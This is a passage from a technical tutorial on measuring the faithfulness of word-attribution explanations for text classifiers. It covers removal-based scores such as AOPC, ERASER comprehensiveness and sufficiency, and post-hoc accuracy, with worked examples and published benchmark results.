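Under ranking A, the probability is 0.05, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40 below its starting value after the four successive removals. AOPC, taken here as the mean of these drops, is 0.3125. Under ranking B the drops are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, so AOPC is 0.1375. No ranking could score higher than A on this text, so even a perfect explanation of this classifier would score only 0.3125.

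For the degradation score, we subtract 0.55 from each probability and divide by 0.40. Ranking A's MoRF curve becomes 1, 0.875, 0, 0, 0 and its LeRF curve becomes 1, 1, 1, 0.875, 0. The gaps between them are 0, 0.125, 1, 0.875 and 0. We calculate the area between the curves with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The points are a quarter of the text apart, so ranking A's degradation score is $0.25 \times (0.125 + 1 + 0.875) = 0.50$. Ranking B's MoRF and LeRF curves are identical, so its score is 0.

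Ranking B puts one of the two important words first, but its AOPC is below 0.1875, the average over all 24 possible orders of the four words. The probability falls sharply only when both *moving* and *superb* are removed, and ranking B removes *moving* last. The low score is fair if the ranking is supposed to show everything the classifier used. If it only has to identify words that are enough for the prediction, *superb* alone would do, and ranking B would score well on sufficiency for putting it first.

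For the degradation score, the random baseline is zero, because reversing a random order gives another random order and the LeRF and MoRF curves therefore coincide on average. For AOPC, the evaluator has to measure the baseline, because removing words at random also lowers the probability. The stopping point matters here as well, since rankings A and B would tie at 0.05 after one removal.

### Comprehensiveness and the ERASER benchmark

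Language researchers often use a version of this test from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*. ERASER is a collection of seven data sets on which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues call such a passage a rationale. Their benchmark scores a model's rationales both for agreement with the human ones and for faithfulness. One of the faithfulness measures is comprehensiveness:

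$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

where $r$ is the rationale and $x \setminus r$ is the text without it. A high value means that the removed words influenced the prediction, and a negative value means that the model became more confident without them.

An attribution ranks all the words but doesn't mark where the rationale ends. DeYoung and colleagues first suggest removing as many top-scored words as people marked on average in that data set. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) point out in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that this number is unavailable when nobody has marked any rationales, and that using it makes scores from different data sets incomparable. DeYoung and colleagues also propose an aggregate score, which combines the five drops from removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. This needs only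 five extra runs of the model per text, however long the text is.

The five cuts suit long documents better than short ones. ERASER's reports of clinical trials average 4,761 tokens, so the top 1% is about 48 tokens. The sentence pairs in its version of SNLI average 16 tokens, so even the top 5% is less than one token, and an evaluator has to decide whether to round the 1% and 5% cuts up to one token or down to none. Four of the five cuts also remove a fifth of the text or less, so the aggregate gives more weight to the top of the ranking than a mean over every removal would.

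### One name for several calculations

DeYoung and colleagues also call their aggregate AOPC, a name other researchers use for different sums. The original formula adds up the drops from $k = 0$ to $L$ and divides by $L + 1$. The first term, for the untouched picture, is always zero but counts in the average. Chen and colleagues start their sum at the first removal but divide by one more than the number of removals, which gives the same result. DeYoung and colleagues divide the sum of their five drops by six, whereas Zaman and Belinkov describe the aggregate as an average over the five cuts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) keeps the division by $L + 1$ and treats AOPC and comprehensiveness as pooling the drops in the same way.

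Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, use the name AOPC for a simpler measure, the average drop after a single cut that removes the top $k$ per cent of the words. This gives one point on the degradation curve rather than an area.

The next table applies these calculations to the invented film review.

| Calculation | Ranking A | Ranking B |
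|---|---|---|
| Drop after a single cut at half the words | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Mean over four removals | 0.3125 | 0.1375 |
| The same four drops divided by five | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| ERASER's five cuts, rounded up to whole words, divided by six | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Ranking A's score ranges from 0.10 to 0.40 across the rows, even though the attribution, the text and the classifier are the same in each. Changing the divisor scales every score in a study by the same factor, so the methods stay in the same order. Changing the cuts can reverse that order, as it did for occlusion and integrated gradients. A published AOPC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the cuts and the divisor.

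### Random baselines and the ERASER results

DeYoung and colleagues tested attributions from attention weights, gradients and LIME on one model per data set. They added the average of ten random rankings for comparison. The table shows aggregate comprehensiveness.

| Data set | Task | Average tokens | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Finding a treatment's effect in a trial report | 4,761 | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
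| BoolQ | Answering yes/no questions from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 |
| Movie Reviews | Judging sentiment | 774 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | Checking claims against sources | 327 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | Checking answers about a passage | 303 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | Answering common-sense questions | 28 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
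| e-SNLI | Comparing two sentences | 16 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

The other columns need to be compared with the random column. Attention scores more than twice as high on CoS-E (0.080) as on FEVER (0.037), but random rankings score 0.072 and 0.034, so attention is barely better than chance on either dataset. On Movie Reviews, it beats chance by a much larger margin, 0.071.

The first two rows show very little. The documents were too long for DeYoung and colleagues to run BERT, so they used a weaker network, which scored only 0.429 and 0.471 on F1, a measure of accuracy. They observe that models that perform poorly on the task tend to show only marginal differences between rankings. This makes sense, because no word can have much effect on the output of a model that hardly uses the text.

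On five of the seven data sets, attention's rankings agreed more closely with the human rationales than those of gradients or LIME did. On BoolQ, attention scored 0.525 on a measure of ranking agreement, compared with about 0.07 for gradients, LIME and random scores. Yet removing attention's top words from the same documents lowered the probability by only 0.010. The attention weights were plausible without having much visible effect on the prediction, but it's hard to draw a stronger conclusion from such a weak model.

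LIME comes first on six of the seven data sets. Some of its lead may come from its similarity to the test, since LIME also removes words and fits its scores to the resulting probabilities. On IMDB film reviews, however, Chen, Zheng and Ji found that removing LIME's top words caused only the second-largest drop of eight methods, 0.764, on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. On BERT, LIME had the smallest drop of seven methods, 0.060, compared with 0.335 for leave-one-out.

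One possible cause is the number of altered texts LIME used in each study, because a long review has far more combinations of words than a sentence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LIME also came last for BERT on SST, a collection of single sentences. It scored 0.134 there, while every other method scored at least 0.410. LIME came first on ERASER's film-review model, which also used BERT, with an LSTM on top. So a good score for LIME in one paper is weak evidence of how it will do with another model and other settings.

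Zaman and Belinkov tried to test attributions without removing words. They reason that a faithful method should explain similar inputs in similar ways. They gave a multilingual classifier a sentence pair in English and in translation, matched the words between the two versions, and measured how well the attributions agreed. The correlation was 0.72 for gradients multiplied by the input and 0.04 for LIME.

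Agreement between translations is better evidence of a method's stability than of its faithfulness. A score based on the size of a layer's activations reached a correlation of 0.70, and it was the same whether Zaman and Belinkov used it to explain the top prediction or the loss, a measure of the model's error. Such a score would agree across languages even if it had nothing to do with why the model chose its label. LIME draws its altered texts at random, so its scores vary between runs, which probably explains part of its low correlation.

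### A degradation test on BERT

Jiang and colleagues adapted IBA to BERT and compared it with integrated gradients, LIME and random scores. They fine-tuned BERT on film reviews from IMDB, news articles from AG News, and two collections of sentence pairs, MNLI and RTE. MNLI has two test sets, matched and mismatched. They ran the degraded texts through the original model, without the noise that IBA uses to find important words. They plotted whole curves and also reported the drop in probability after removing the top 11% of the tokens.

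| Data set | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| AG News | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| RTE | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

On IMDB, removing IBA's top words caused a drop about two and a half times as large as removing those of integrated gradients, and six times as large as removing LIME's. IBA's drop on matched MNLI was larger still, at 0.374, but removing random words already caused a drop of 0.106 there. IBA's drop exceeded the random drop by 0.268 on matched MNLI and 0.218 on IMDB, a smaller difference between the datasets than in the raw drops. LIME's drop on RTE was only 0.002 larger than the random one.

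The AG News results don't separate the three methods, whose drops all lie between 0.029 and 0.036. IBA's drop is the smallest, although the paper's abstract says that IBA outperforms the other two methods on four data sets. That claim may rest on later parts of the curves. The drops are probably small because a news article contains many clues to its topic. If an article about a football match loses a ninth of its words, plenty of others still point to sport. This would be the same effect that Samek and colleagues saw in cluttered scenes. Removing more words might reveal a difference between the methods, but it would also make the remaining text stranger.

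The choice of layer may have helped IBA in the comparison. IBA can add noise after any of BERT's 12 layers, and Jiang and colleagues added it after layer 9. They also ran the degradation test with different layers on 1,000 IMDB texts, and layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best results. If they used those results to pick layer 9, they tuned IBA on the same test they used to rank it, at least for IMDB. They also cite a finding that stopping BERT's computation at layer 8 or 9 gives results not much worse than running all 12 layers, which is an independent reason to expect useful information there. A cleaner design would choose the layer on one set of texts and report the scores on another.

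Jiang and colleagues also rescale their curves to run from 1 to 0, which they say makes the results independent of the model's quality and easy to compare across models. Rescaling removes differences in where the curves start and end, but models can still differ in how many words they rely on, which also affects how steeply a curve falls.

### Counting removals until the decision flips

An evaluator can check whether the predicted label changes, instead of measuring probabilities. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied this test to attention weights in text classifiers. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recorded whether the label changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight from the same text.

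Only texts in which exactly one of the two erasures flips the decision are informative. If attention weights reflect importance, erasing the largest weight should often flip a decision that the random erasure leaves unchanged, and the reverse should almost never happen. Serrano and Smith describe the single-weight results as tentatively positive for attention. But in many texts neither erasure changed the decision, so those texts provided no evidence about which weight mattered more.

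Erasing several weights avoids this problem. Serrano and Smith also removed weights in order of importance until the decision flipped, and counted the removals. A better ranking needs fewer. DeYoung and colleagues cite this work as consistent with their own finding that gradients and LIME identify more influential words than attention does.

Setting a word's attention weight to zero differs from removing the word because, in many of these networks, layers before the attention layer have already mixed information from neighbouring words. If the weight on *superb* goes to zero, the vector at *film* may still carry some of what *superb* contributed. The test therefore shows how much the final decision depends on a position inside the network, and only indirectly how much it depends on the word at that position.

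The number of words removed before the label flips is easy to explain, but it ignores how far the classifier's probability moves. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, but a much larger fall from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. In the film-review example, no ranking flips the label, because the classifier still gives the positive class 0.55 after every word is removed. The evaluator must either assign such texts a maximum count or leave them out, which biases the sample towards texts whose labels are easier to flip. The count is also slower to compute than ERASER's five cuts, since it may require running the classifier once for every word.

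### Comparison with human judgements

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested whether these scores are related to how useful an explanation is to people. Her automatic measures included AOPC and the switching point, the share of words an evaluator has to delete, most important first, before the predicted class changes. In the human part of the study, crowd workers saw a text with its top-scored words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. Nguyen treated an explanation as more informative when more of these guesses were correct.

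The automatic measures correlated moderately with the crowd workers' results, and several other factors also affected the human judgements. The correlation is some evidence that AOPC is related to what readers get from an explanation. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because people can guess correctly from highlighted words only if those words mean roughly the same to them as to the classifier.

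The invented hotel classifier, which labels every review containing *manager* as negative, shows how an explanation can score well on AOPC but badly on post-hoc accuracy. Highlighting *manager* in "The room was spotless and the manager thanked us" is a faithful explanation, and removing the word would give it an excellent AOPC. But most readers who saw that highlight would guess that the classifier labeled the review positive. A moderate correlation between the two scores is about what one would expect if most classifiers usually, but not always, use words as people do.

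### Removal scores in 2026

Researchers still rank explanation methods by removing parts of the input and seeing how the output changes. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods with 17 metrics on models that use a document's text, page layout and image together. Several of the metrics measure how the output changes when parts of the document are replaced with a neutral baseline. To choose that baseline, they ran a test like that of Hase and colleagues, replacing random parts at levels from 10% to 80% and checking how much the model's performance fell.

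In *DocXEval*, occlusion was the most faithful method overall and one of the simplest tested, which suggests that more elaborate explanations may not be better. But occlusion replaces part of the input and measures the change in the output, which is very close to what a removal metric does. Kim and colleagues' method had the same kind of advantage when they tested it with its own replacement words. Several of the faithfulness metrics in *DocXEval* agreed moderately or strongly, but if they all rely on replacing parts of the document, they could share a bias towards occlusion.

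## Keeping only the top words: post-hoc accuracy and sufficiency

An evaluator can also reverse the removal test by keeping only the words that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the classifier still makes the same prediction. If the explanation identifies the words that the prediction depends on, a few of them should be enough to reproduce it.

Post-hoc accuracy is the share of texts on which they are enough. For $M$ texts, with $v$ words kept in each, it is

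$$\text{post-hoc-acc}(v) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[ y_v^{(m)} = y^{(m)} \right]$$

Here $y^{(m)}$ is the label the classifier predicts for the whole of text $m$, $y_v^{(m)}$ is the label it predicts from the top $v$ words, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if a classifier labels a positive review negative, and does so again when it receives only the top four words, the review counts as a match. That is reasonable, because an explanation has to account for the classifier's mistakes too. But the name is misleading, since a classifier that is wrong half the time can have a post-hoc accuracy of 1.

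### From L2X to word masks

Post-hoc accuracy comes from the 2018 paper on L2X, a method that trains a selector network to pick the most informative words of each text. Chen and colleagues used L2X to explain a convolutional network, which detects short runs of neighbouring words. The network labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words. L2X picked ten from each, and the researchers replaced the rest with zeros. The network then gave the same label as before for over 90% of the test reviews.

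Chen and colleagues also tested L2X on larger units. When it picked a single sentence from each review to explain a different network, the network gave the same label from that sentence alone for just over 84% of reviews. In images of handwritten 3s and 8s, four patches out of 49 preserved 95.8% of the predictions. Crowd workers who saw only the ten words L2X picked from a review agreed with the network's label 84.4% of the time, which suggests that the words were plausible as well. But the paper reports these results only for L2X, so readers can't tell how well another method, or ten random words, would have done.

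In 2020, Chen and Ji used the measure to compare classifiers. They inserted a layer that learns a probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary during training. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, sentiment words such as *funnest* and *craveable* had probabilities above 0.8, while the most common words stayed around 0.5. Each word's probability is the same in every text, so it describes the word's importance to the task as a whole. For the test, they kept the $k$ words with the highest probabilities in each text, for $k$ from 1 to 10.

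On seven data sets, Chen and Ji's models had higher post-hoc accuracy than models trained with a version of IBA in place of the mask layer. With a convolutional network and an LSTM, keeping only the top two words gave a post-hoc accuracy of about 80%, even on IMDB. BERT scored lower, and they suggest that it relies on more of the context.

Each score belongs to a different classifier, so the result is about the training methods. It may also favour the word masks, because a classifier trained with them has already seen many texts with words zeroed out, whereas one trained with IBA has seen noise. The data sets have between two and six labels, and 80% is more impressive on those with more labels, because random guessing would match the original prediction 50% of the time with two labels and 17% with six.

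The 2021 study by Chen and colleagues again compared explanations of the same classifier. Given only GMASK's top four words, BERT repeated its original prediction about 80% of the time on three of the four data sets. GMASK had an advantage because its training objective is almost exactly what post-hoc accuracy measures.

### Sufficiency

Sufficiency uses the change in probability instead of the change in label. DeYoung and colleagues define it for a rationale $r$ as

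$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

Lower values are better, unlike for comprehensiveness. Zero means the classifier is as confident when given only the kept words as when given the whole text, and a negative value means it is more confident with only the kept words. The aggregate version uses the same five cuts as comprehensiveness.

The invented classifier for "a moving superb film" shows how the two measures differ. It gives the positive class a probability of at least 0.55 whichever words remain, so every ranking has a post-hoc accuracy of 1, including one that starts with *a*. Sufficiency distinguishes the rankings, because keeping only *superb* lowers that probability by 0.05, while keeping only *a* lowers it by 0.40. The table adds a deliberately bad ranking C to the earlier rankings A and B.

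| Words kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc accuracy, any ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency, A: *superb, moving, a, film* | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, B: *superb, a, film, moving* | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sufficiency, C: *a, film, superb, moving* | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 |

DeYoung and colleagues measured aggregate sufficiency on the same models and data sets as comprehensiveness:

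| Data set | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 |
| BoolQ | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.330 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| FEVER | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| MultiRC | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 |
| CoS-E | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| e-SNLI | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 |

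All three methods clearly beat random rankings on Movie Reviews. On FEVER, attention ties with random rankings at 0.122, and gradients do slightly worse. On e-SNLI, attention does much worse than random, although it does slightly better than random on comprehensiveness. Its top words therefore have some influence on the prediction, but they support it less well on their own than random words do. The e-SNLI values are high for every method because the texts are so short that four of the five cuts keep about three tokens or fewer.

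LIME's value of −0.154 on BoolQ means that the network gave its prediction a higher probability with only LIME's top words than with the whole document. This can happen when an explanation leaves out evidence against the prediction. Suppose a review praises the acting but complains about the plot, and a classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.70. If *superb* alone gets 0.90, its sufficiency is −0.20, which counts as better than a perfect match. But a reader who sees only *superb* can't tell that the complaint lowered the probability.

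Chen and Ji's word masks did less well on sufficiency than on post-hoc accuracy. Yan, He and Gui (2022), in *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification*, tested them on film reviews against their own classifier, HINT, and HAN, an older network that weights words and sentences by attention. When the researchers kept only a small share of the words, the masks did worse than both, but the gap with HAN narrowed above 20%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the 2020 test compared the masks with different methods, and because a label can stay the same while its probability falls a long way.

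### Easy ways to pass

A classifier that falls back on one class when it has little text will make any explanation look good. Suppose a spam filter labels 900 of 1,000 messages as genuine, and defaults to that label when it finds nothing suspicious. If we keep three random words from each message, the filter will probably label nearly all of them genuine, and post-hoc accuracy will be about 0.90. If an attribution instead finds the suspicious words in 60 of the 100 spam messages, post-hoc accuracy is 0.96. The gain is only about 0.06, even though the attribution has recovered 60% of the predictions that random words could not.

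Scoring each predicted label separately makes this clear. Random words score 1 on the genuine messages and 0 on the spam, while the words chosen by attribution score 1 and 0.6. Sufficiency should also be scored separately for each label, because the probability of the fallback class will stay high on most genuine messages whichever words we keep. Chen and colleagues found extremely high post-hoc accuracy for every explanation method with DAttn on MRPC. An evaluator who sees a result like this should check for a fallback class.

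Like decision flips, post-hoc accuracy also ignores any change in confidence that doesn't change the predicted label. The problem gets worse with more labels. In a two-class task, the predicted class must have a probability of at least 0.5, but with six classes 0.17 can be enough. The probability could therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.20 without changing the label, and the explanation would still pass.

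Sufficiency measures that fall, but neither measure penalises an explanation for leaving out redundant evidence. The classifier in the film example uses *moving* and *superb* equally. An explanation containing only *superb* has a post-hoc accuracy of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.05, though it omits half of what the classifier used. Comprehensiveness detects the omission, because the probability hardly falls until both words are removed. Evaluators who report sufficiency should therefore also report comprehensiveness.

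Keeping only the top words also usually leaves much stranger text than removing them does. Keeping ten words of a 231-word review removes 96% of it. Feng and colleagues' shortened inputs, such as the single word "dancing", would all score 1 on post-hoc accuracy, even though people often couldn't label them.

### What random words add to the test

A high score means that the kept words are enough for this classifier to reach the same label when the evaluator removes the others in this particular way. That would be useful to someone who wants to know whether a spam filter can flag a message from three words alone. But a high score doesn't establish that the classifier relied on those words when it had the whole text, or that it ignored the rest.

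To judge whether a score is high, the evaluator needs to know what score random words would get. For every value of $v$ they report, they should draw $v$ random words from each text, run the classifier on them, and repeat this several times. Each $v$ needs its own baseline because random words do better as $v$ increases. In the question dataset that Chen and Ji used, the average text has ten words, so at $v = 10$ there is often nothing left to remove and every ranking scores close to 1. Differences between methods are informative only at values of $v$ where random words still do badly.

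Small differences in post-hoc accuracy are hard to distinguish from chance unless the test uses many texts. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used 2,000 texts from each of their three larger data sets. With that many texts, a post-hoc accuracy of 0.80 has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Random words are also a weak baseline. Most of them will be words like *of* and *the*, so an attribution could beat them by highlighting any emotional word in a film review, whether or not the classifier used it. A stronger baseline would pick words from a fixed sentiment dictionary without using the classifier. If an attribution does no better than the dictionary, the test shows only that the classifier responds to sentiment words.

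### Selectors that give away the label

Methods such as L2X have another problem. The selector processes the whole text before picking any words, so it can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. For example, a selector that keeps one word from each hotel review could keep *the* when the review is positive and *was* when it is negative. The surrogate network trained alongside the selector would learn this code and match the classifier's labels almost perfectly, even though neither word affected the classifier's decision.

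Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can reward such a code. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many features as labels, and that the training objective penalises every extra feature. Under these conditions, the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input, and the second network only has to decode the result. When labels are uncertain, different combinations of kept features can signal different probabilities, and a 20-word text has over a million such combinations.

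Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. They trained L2X to keep a single pixel, and the network trained with it still identified 96.0% of the digits. To detect when the choice of features encodes the label, they propose EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being removed. Since these removals don't depend on the input, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from which features are missing. They then measure its accuracy on the features that a selector has kept.

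| Method | Accuracy of the method's own network | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so L2X's pixel was almost useless to a network that hadn't learned the code. INVASE and BASE-X also train the selector and the predicting network together. Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the predicting network only on inputs with features removed at random, so the selector has to pick features that are informative in themselves. EVAL-X is trained the same way, which gives REAL-X an advantage in the comparison. But two radiologists also preferred REAL-X's explanations of 50 chest X-rays, giving it an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

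The single pixel is an extreme case. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest features while staying within five percentage points of the accuracy on whole images, and a selector that uses a code will do well under that rule. Such inputs are also hard for EVAL-X because it was not trained on them. Random removal leaves about 392 of an image's 784 pixels, and practically never just one. The low score is surely right, since no network could identify most digits from one pixel. An EVAL-X score for ten words of a long review would be harder to trust, unless the network was also trained on texts with far more than half their words missing.

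Selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, doctors should look at a heart scan, but if the test is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could pick the scan for one patient and the X-ray for another without picking the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test result.

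They tested this on three artificial data sets in which the sign of one number determined which of the others produced the label. REAL-X always selected that number, while L2X did so in 24% to 62% of cases. Accuracy hardly reflected this difference. On the data set where L2X missed the number most often, EVAL-X was 68.4% accurate with L2X's selections and 68.6% with REAL-X's. An explanation can therefore omit an input that matters in every case with almost no loss of accuracy.

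*Explaining by Removing* points out that L2X measures information in the intended sense only if the surrogate gives the true probability of each label for any set of kept words. A surrogate that reads a code would not do this. But the 2018 test of L2X on film reviews ran the kept words through the original classifier. That network had never trained with the selector, so it could not have learned a code such as *the* for positive. The score above 90% must come from words that the classifier itself responds to.

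Jethani and colleagues raise a different objection to this version of the test, the out-of-distribution problem. Training a new classifier on the kept words, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, would solve that problem but let the classifier learn the code. EVAL-X avoids both problems, but it is another network, trained in these experiments on the labels in the data. Its accuracy shows whether the kept features predict the right answer, but the classifier under study might have reached its answer in another way.

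A selector can also give away the label without a code, by picking any negative-sounding word when the review is negative. Take the review "I put this on to escape a boring evening. Avoid it." BERT might use the context to link *boring* to the evening and base its prediction on *Avoid*. If the evaluator keeps only *boring*, the classifier will probably still predict negative, and the explanation passes.

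EVAL-X doesn't reliably catch this kind of selection either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built with no access to the classifier beyond its predicted labels. On film reviews, EVAL-X reached an accuracy of 83.7% with ten tokens chosen this way. That was high enough to pass its check for encoded labels, which flags a drop of more than 10% from the normal accuracy. Such explanations can't show how the classifier reached its decision, because they would be the same for any classifier that predicted the same labels. They would also make a good baseline for post-hoc accuracy, much harder to beat than random words.

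## When the measures disagree: a decomposable attention model and BERT on four data sets

AOPC, the degradation score and post-hoc accuracy can rank explanation methods differently, even when all three are computed from the same ranking of words. In 2021, Chen and colleagues computed all three for LIME, L2X, IBA, IMASK and GMASK, on both DAttn and BERT. They used four data sets of text pairs. One is e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations. For the other three, Quora, QQP and MRPC, the task is to classify whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC contains sentences from online news. Quora and QQP both contain questions from the website Quora, so they are not fully independent tests.

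A year earlier, Chen and Ji had used AOPC to compare models trained with word masks against ordinary models, and post-hoc accuracy to compare them against models trained with IBA. The models trained with word masks did better in both comparisons. Chen and Ji reported that the measures agreed and concluded that they didn't need to run every combination of measure and model. This is a weak form of agreement, because they never used both measures for the same comparison. The 2021 study allows a stricter check.

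### LIME and IBA change places

The clearest conflict is on e-SNLI, where LIME and IBA swap positions when they explain DAttn. Higher is better on both measures.

| Method | AOPC | Rank by AOPC | Degradation score | Rank by degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.354 | 2nd of 5 | 0.423 | 4th of 5 |
| LIME | 0.286 | 5th of 5 | 0.502 | 2nd of 5 |

LIME has the worst AOPC of the five methods for this model but better degradation scores than three of the others.

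Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. Five methods form ten pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by ten. For DAttn on e-SNLI, tau is 0.2, so the two measures agree on six pairs and disagree on four. For BERT it is 0.6, so they agree on eight and disagree on two.

Five methods are too few for these values to be very informative. If we shuffled one of the rankings at random, tau would be 0.2 or higher 41% of the time and 0.6 or higher 12% of the time. So we can't conclude from these values that the measures agree better on BERT than on DAttn.

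All four disagreements on DAttn involve LIME or IBA. Three arise because LIME ranks below IBA and two other methods by AOPC but above them by degradation score. The fourth is between IBA and one of those two methods. GMASK, IMASK and L2X therefore keep the same order among themselves under both measures, and the same method ranks first in both.

### What each measure leaves out

Chen and colleagues' AOPC stops after ten removals, so it doesn't depend on how a method orders the remaining words. The degradation score uses the whole ranking, and its LeRF curve removes the lowest-ranked words first. A method can therefore raise its degradation score by ranking unimportant words last, even if its top ten are mediocre.

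Suppose a sentence pair has 20 words, and only three of them affect the classifier. Removing each one lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 respectively, regardless of which other words are missing. One ranking puts the two strongest words first and second but the weakest last. Another puts two irrelevant words first, followed by the three that matter in order of strength.

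| Positions of the three words | AOPC, mean over ten removals | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 20 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The ranking with the fast start has the better AOPC because it has already lowered the probability by 0.50 after two removals. It has the worse degradation score because its LeRF curve falls at the first removal, which takes out a word that mattered. Both results are correct, since this ranking is better for finding the most influential words quickly, while the other is better for separating words that matter from words that don't.

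Something similar could explain LIME's results on e-SNLI. LIME gives negative scores to words that count against the predicted class, which puts them at the bottom of its ranking. LeRF removes these words first, which can raise the probability of the predicted class and so increase the degradation score. IBA's scores are measured in bits and can't be negative. A word that counts against the prediction still carries information, so IBA may rank it near the middle or even the top. This is only a guess. If it is right, plotting the MoRF and LeRF curves separately for each method should show that LIME's advantage lies mainly in the LeRF curve.

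GMASK only reorders the ten words that IMASK ranks highest, so after ten removals both methods have taken out the same words. Any difference between their AOPC scores must come from the order of removal within those ten. The two methods would score the same on a single cut at ten words, and on post-hoc accuracy with ten words kept. An evaluator has to use smaller cuts to find out whether grouping words helps.

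### Degradation scores above 1

The degradation scores for DAttn on MRPC run from 1.367 to 2.790, so the rescaled curves must have gone outside the range from 0 to 1. This can happen when the denominator, the difference between the average probabilities for whole and empty texts, is small.

Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.80 on whole texts, and that at some point along the curves it has fallen to 0.60 under MoRF and risen to 0.90 under LeRF. The table shows how the rescaled values at that point depend on the probability for an empty text.

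| Probability for an empty text | Rescaled MoRF | Rescaled LeRF | LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.70 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.78 | −9 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.85 | 5 | −1 | −6 |

The actual probabilities under MoRF and LeRF differ by 0.30 in every row. When the empty-text probability is 0.70, dividing by 0.10 turns this difference into a gap of 3. In the last row, the classifier is more confident about an empty text than about the full text, so the denominator is negative and a good ranking gets a negative score.

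Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the area between the original curves can't exceed 1. The best method scored 2.790 on MRPC, so the denominator there must have been below 0.36, and it was probably much smaller. If it was 0.10, for example, the areas between the original curves were about 0.14 for the worst method and 0.28 for the best.

The methods can still be compared with each other, because they all explain the same classifier on the same texts. Their scores share one denominator, which can't change their order as long as it is positive. The best method's original area is also about twice the worst one's, whatever the denominator was. But an evaluator can't compare these scores with those for another data set. LIME's 0.502 on e-SNLI doesn't mean that LIME explained DAttn less faithfully there than the worst method did on MRPC. An average over all four data sets would also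 be misleading, because MRPC would dominate it.

Readers can detect the problem in scores below 1 only if they know the two endpoint probabilities. A score of 0.9 could come from an excellent ranking, or from a mediocre ranking and a small denominator in the score. Studies that use the degradation score should therefore report both endpoints, and preferably the area before rescaling.

### Why every method did well on MRPC

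All five methods also had extremely high post-hoc accuracy for DAttn on MRPC. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's poor performance on this data set. But poor performance doesn't explain why its predictions hardly change, because post-hoc accuracy doesn't depend on the correct label. A classifier could be wrong on a third of the pairs and still change its prediction whenever most of the words are removed.

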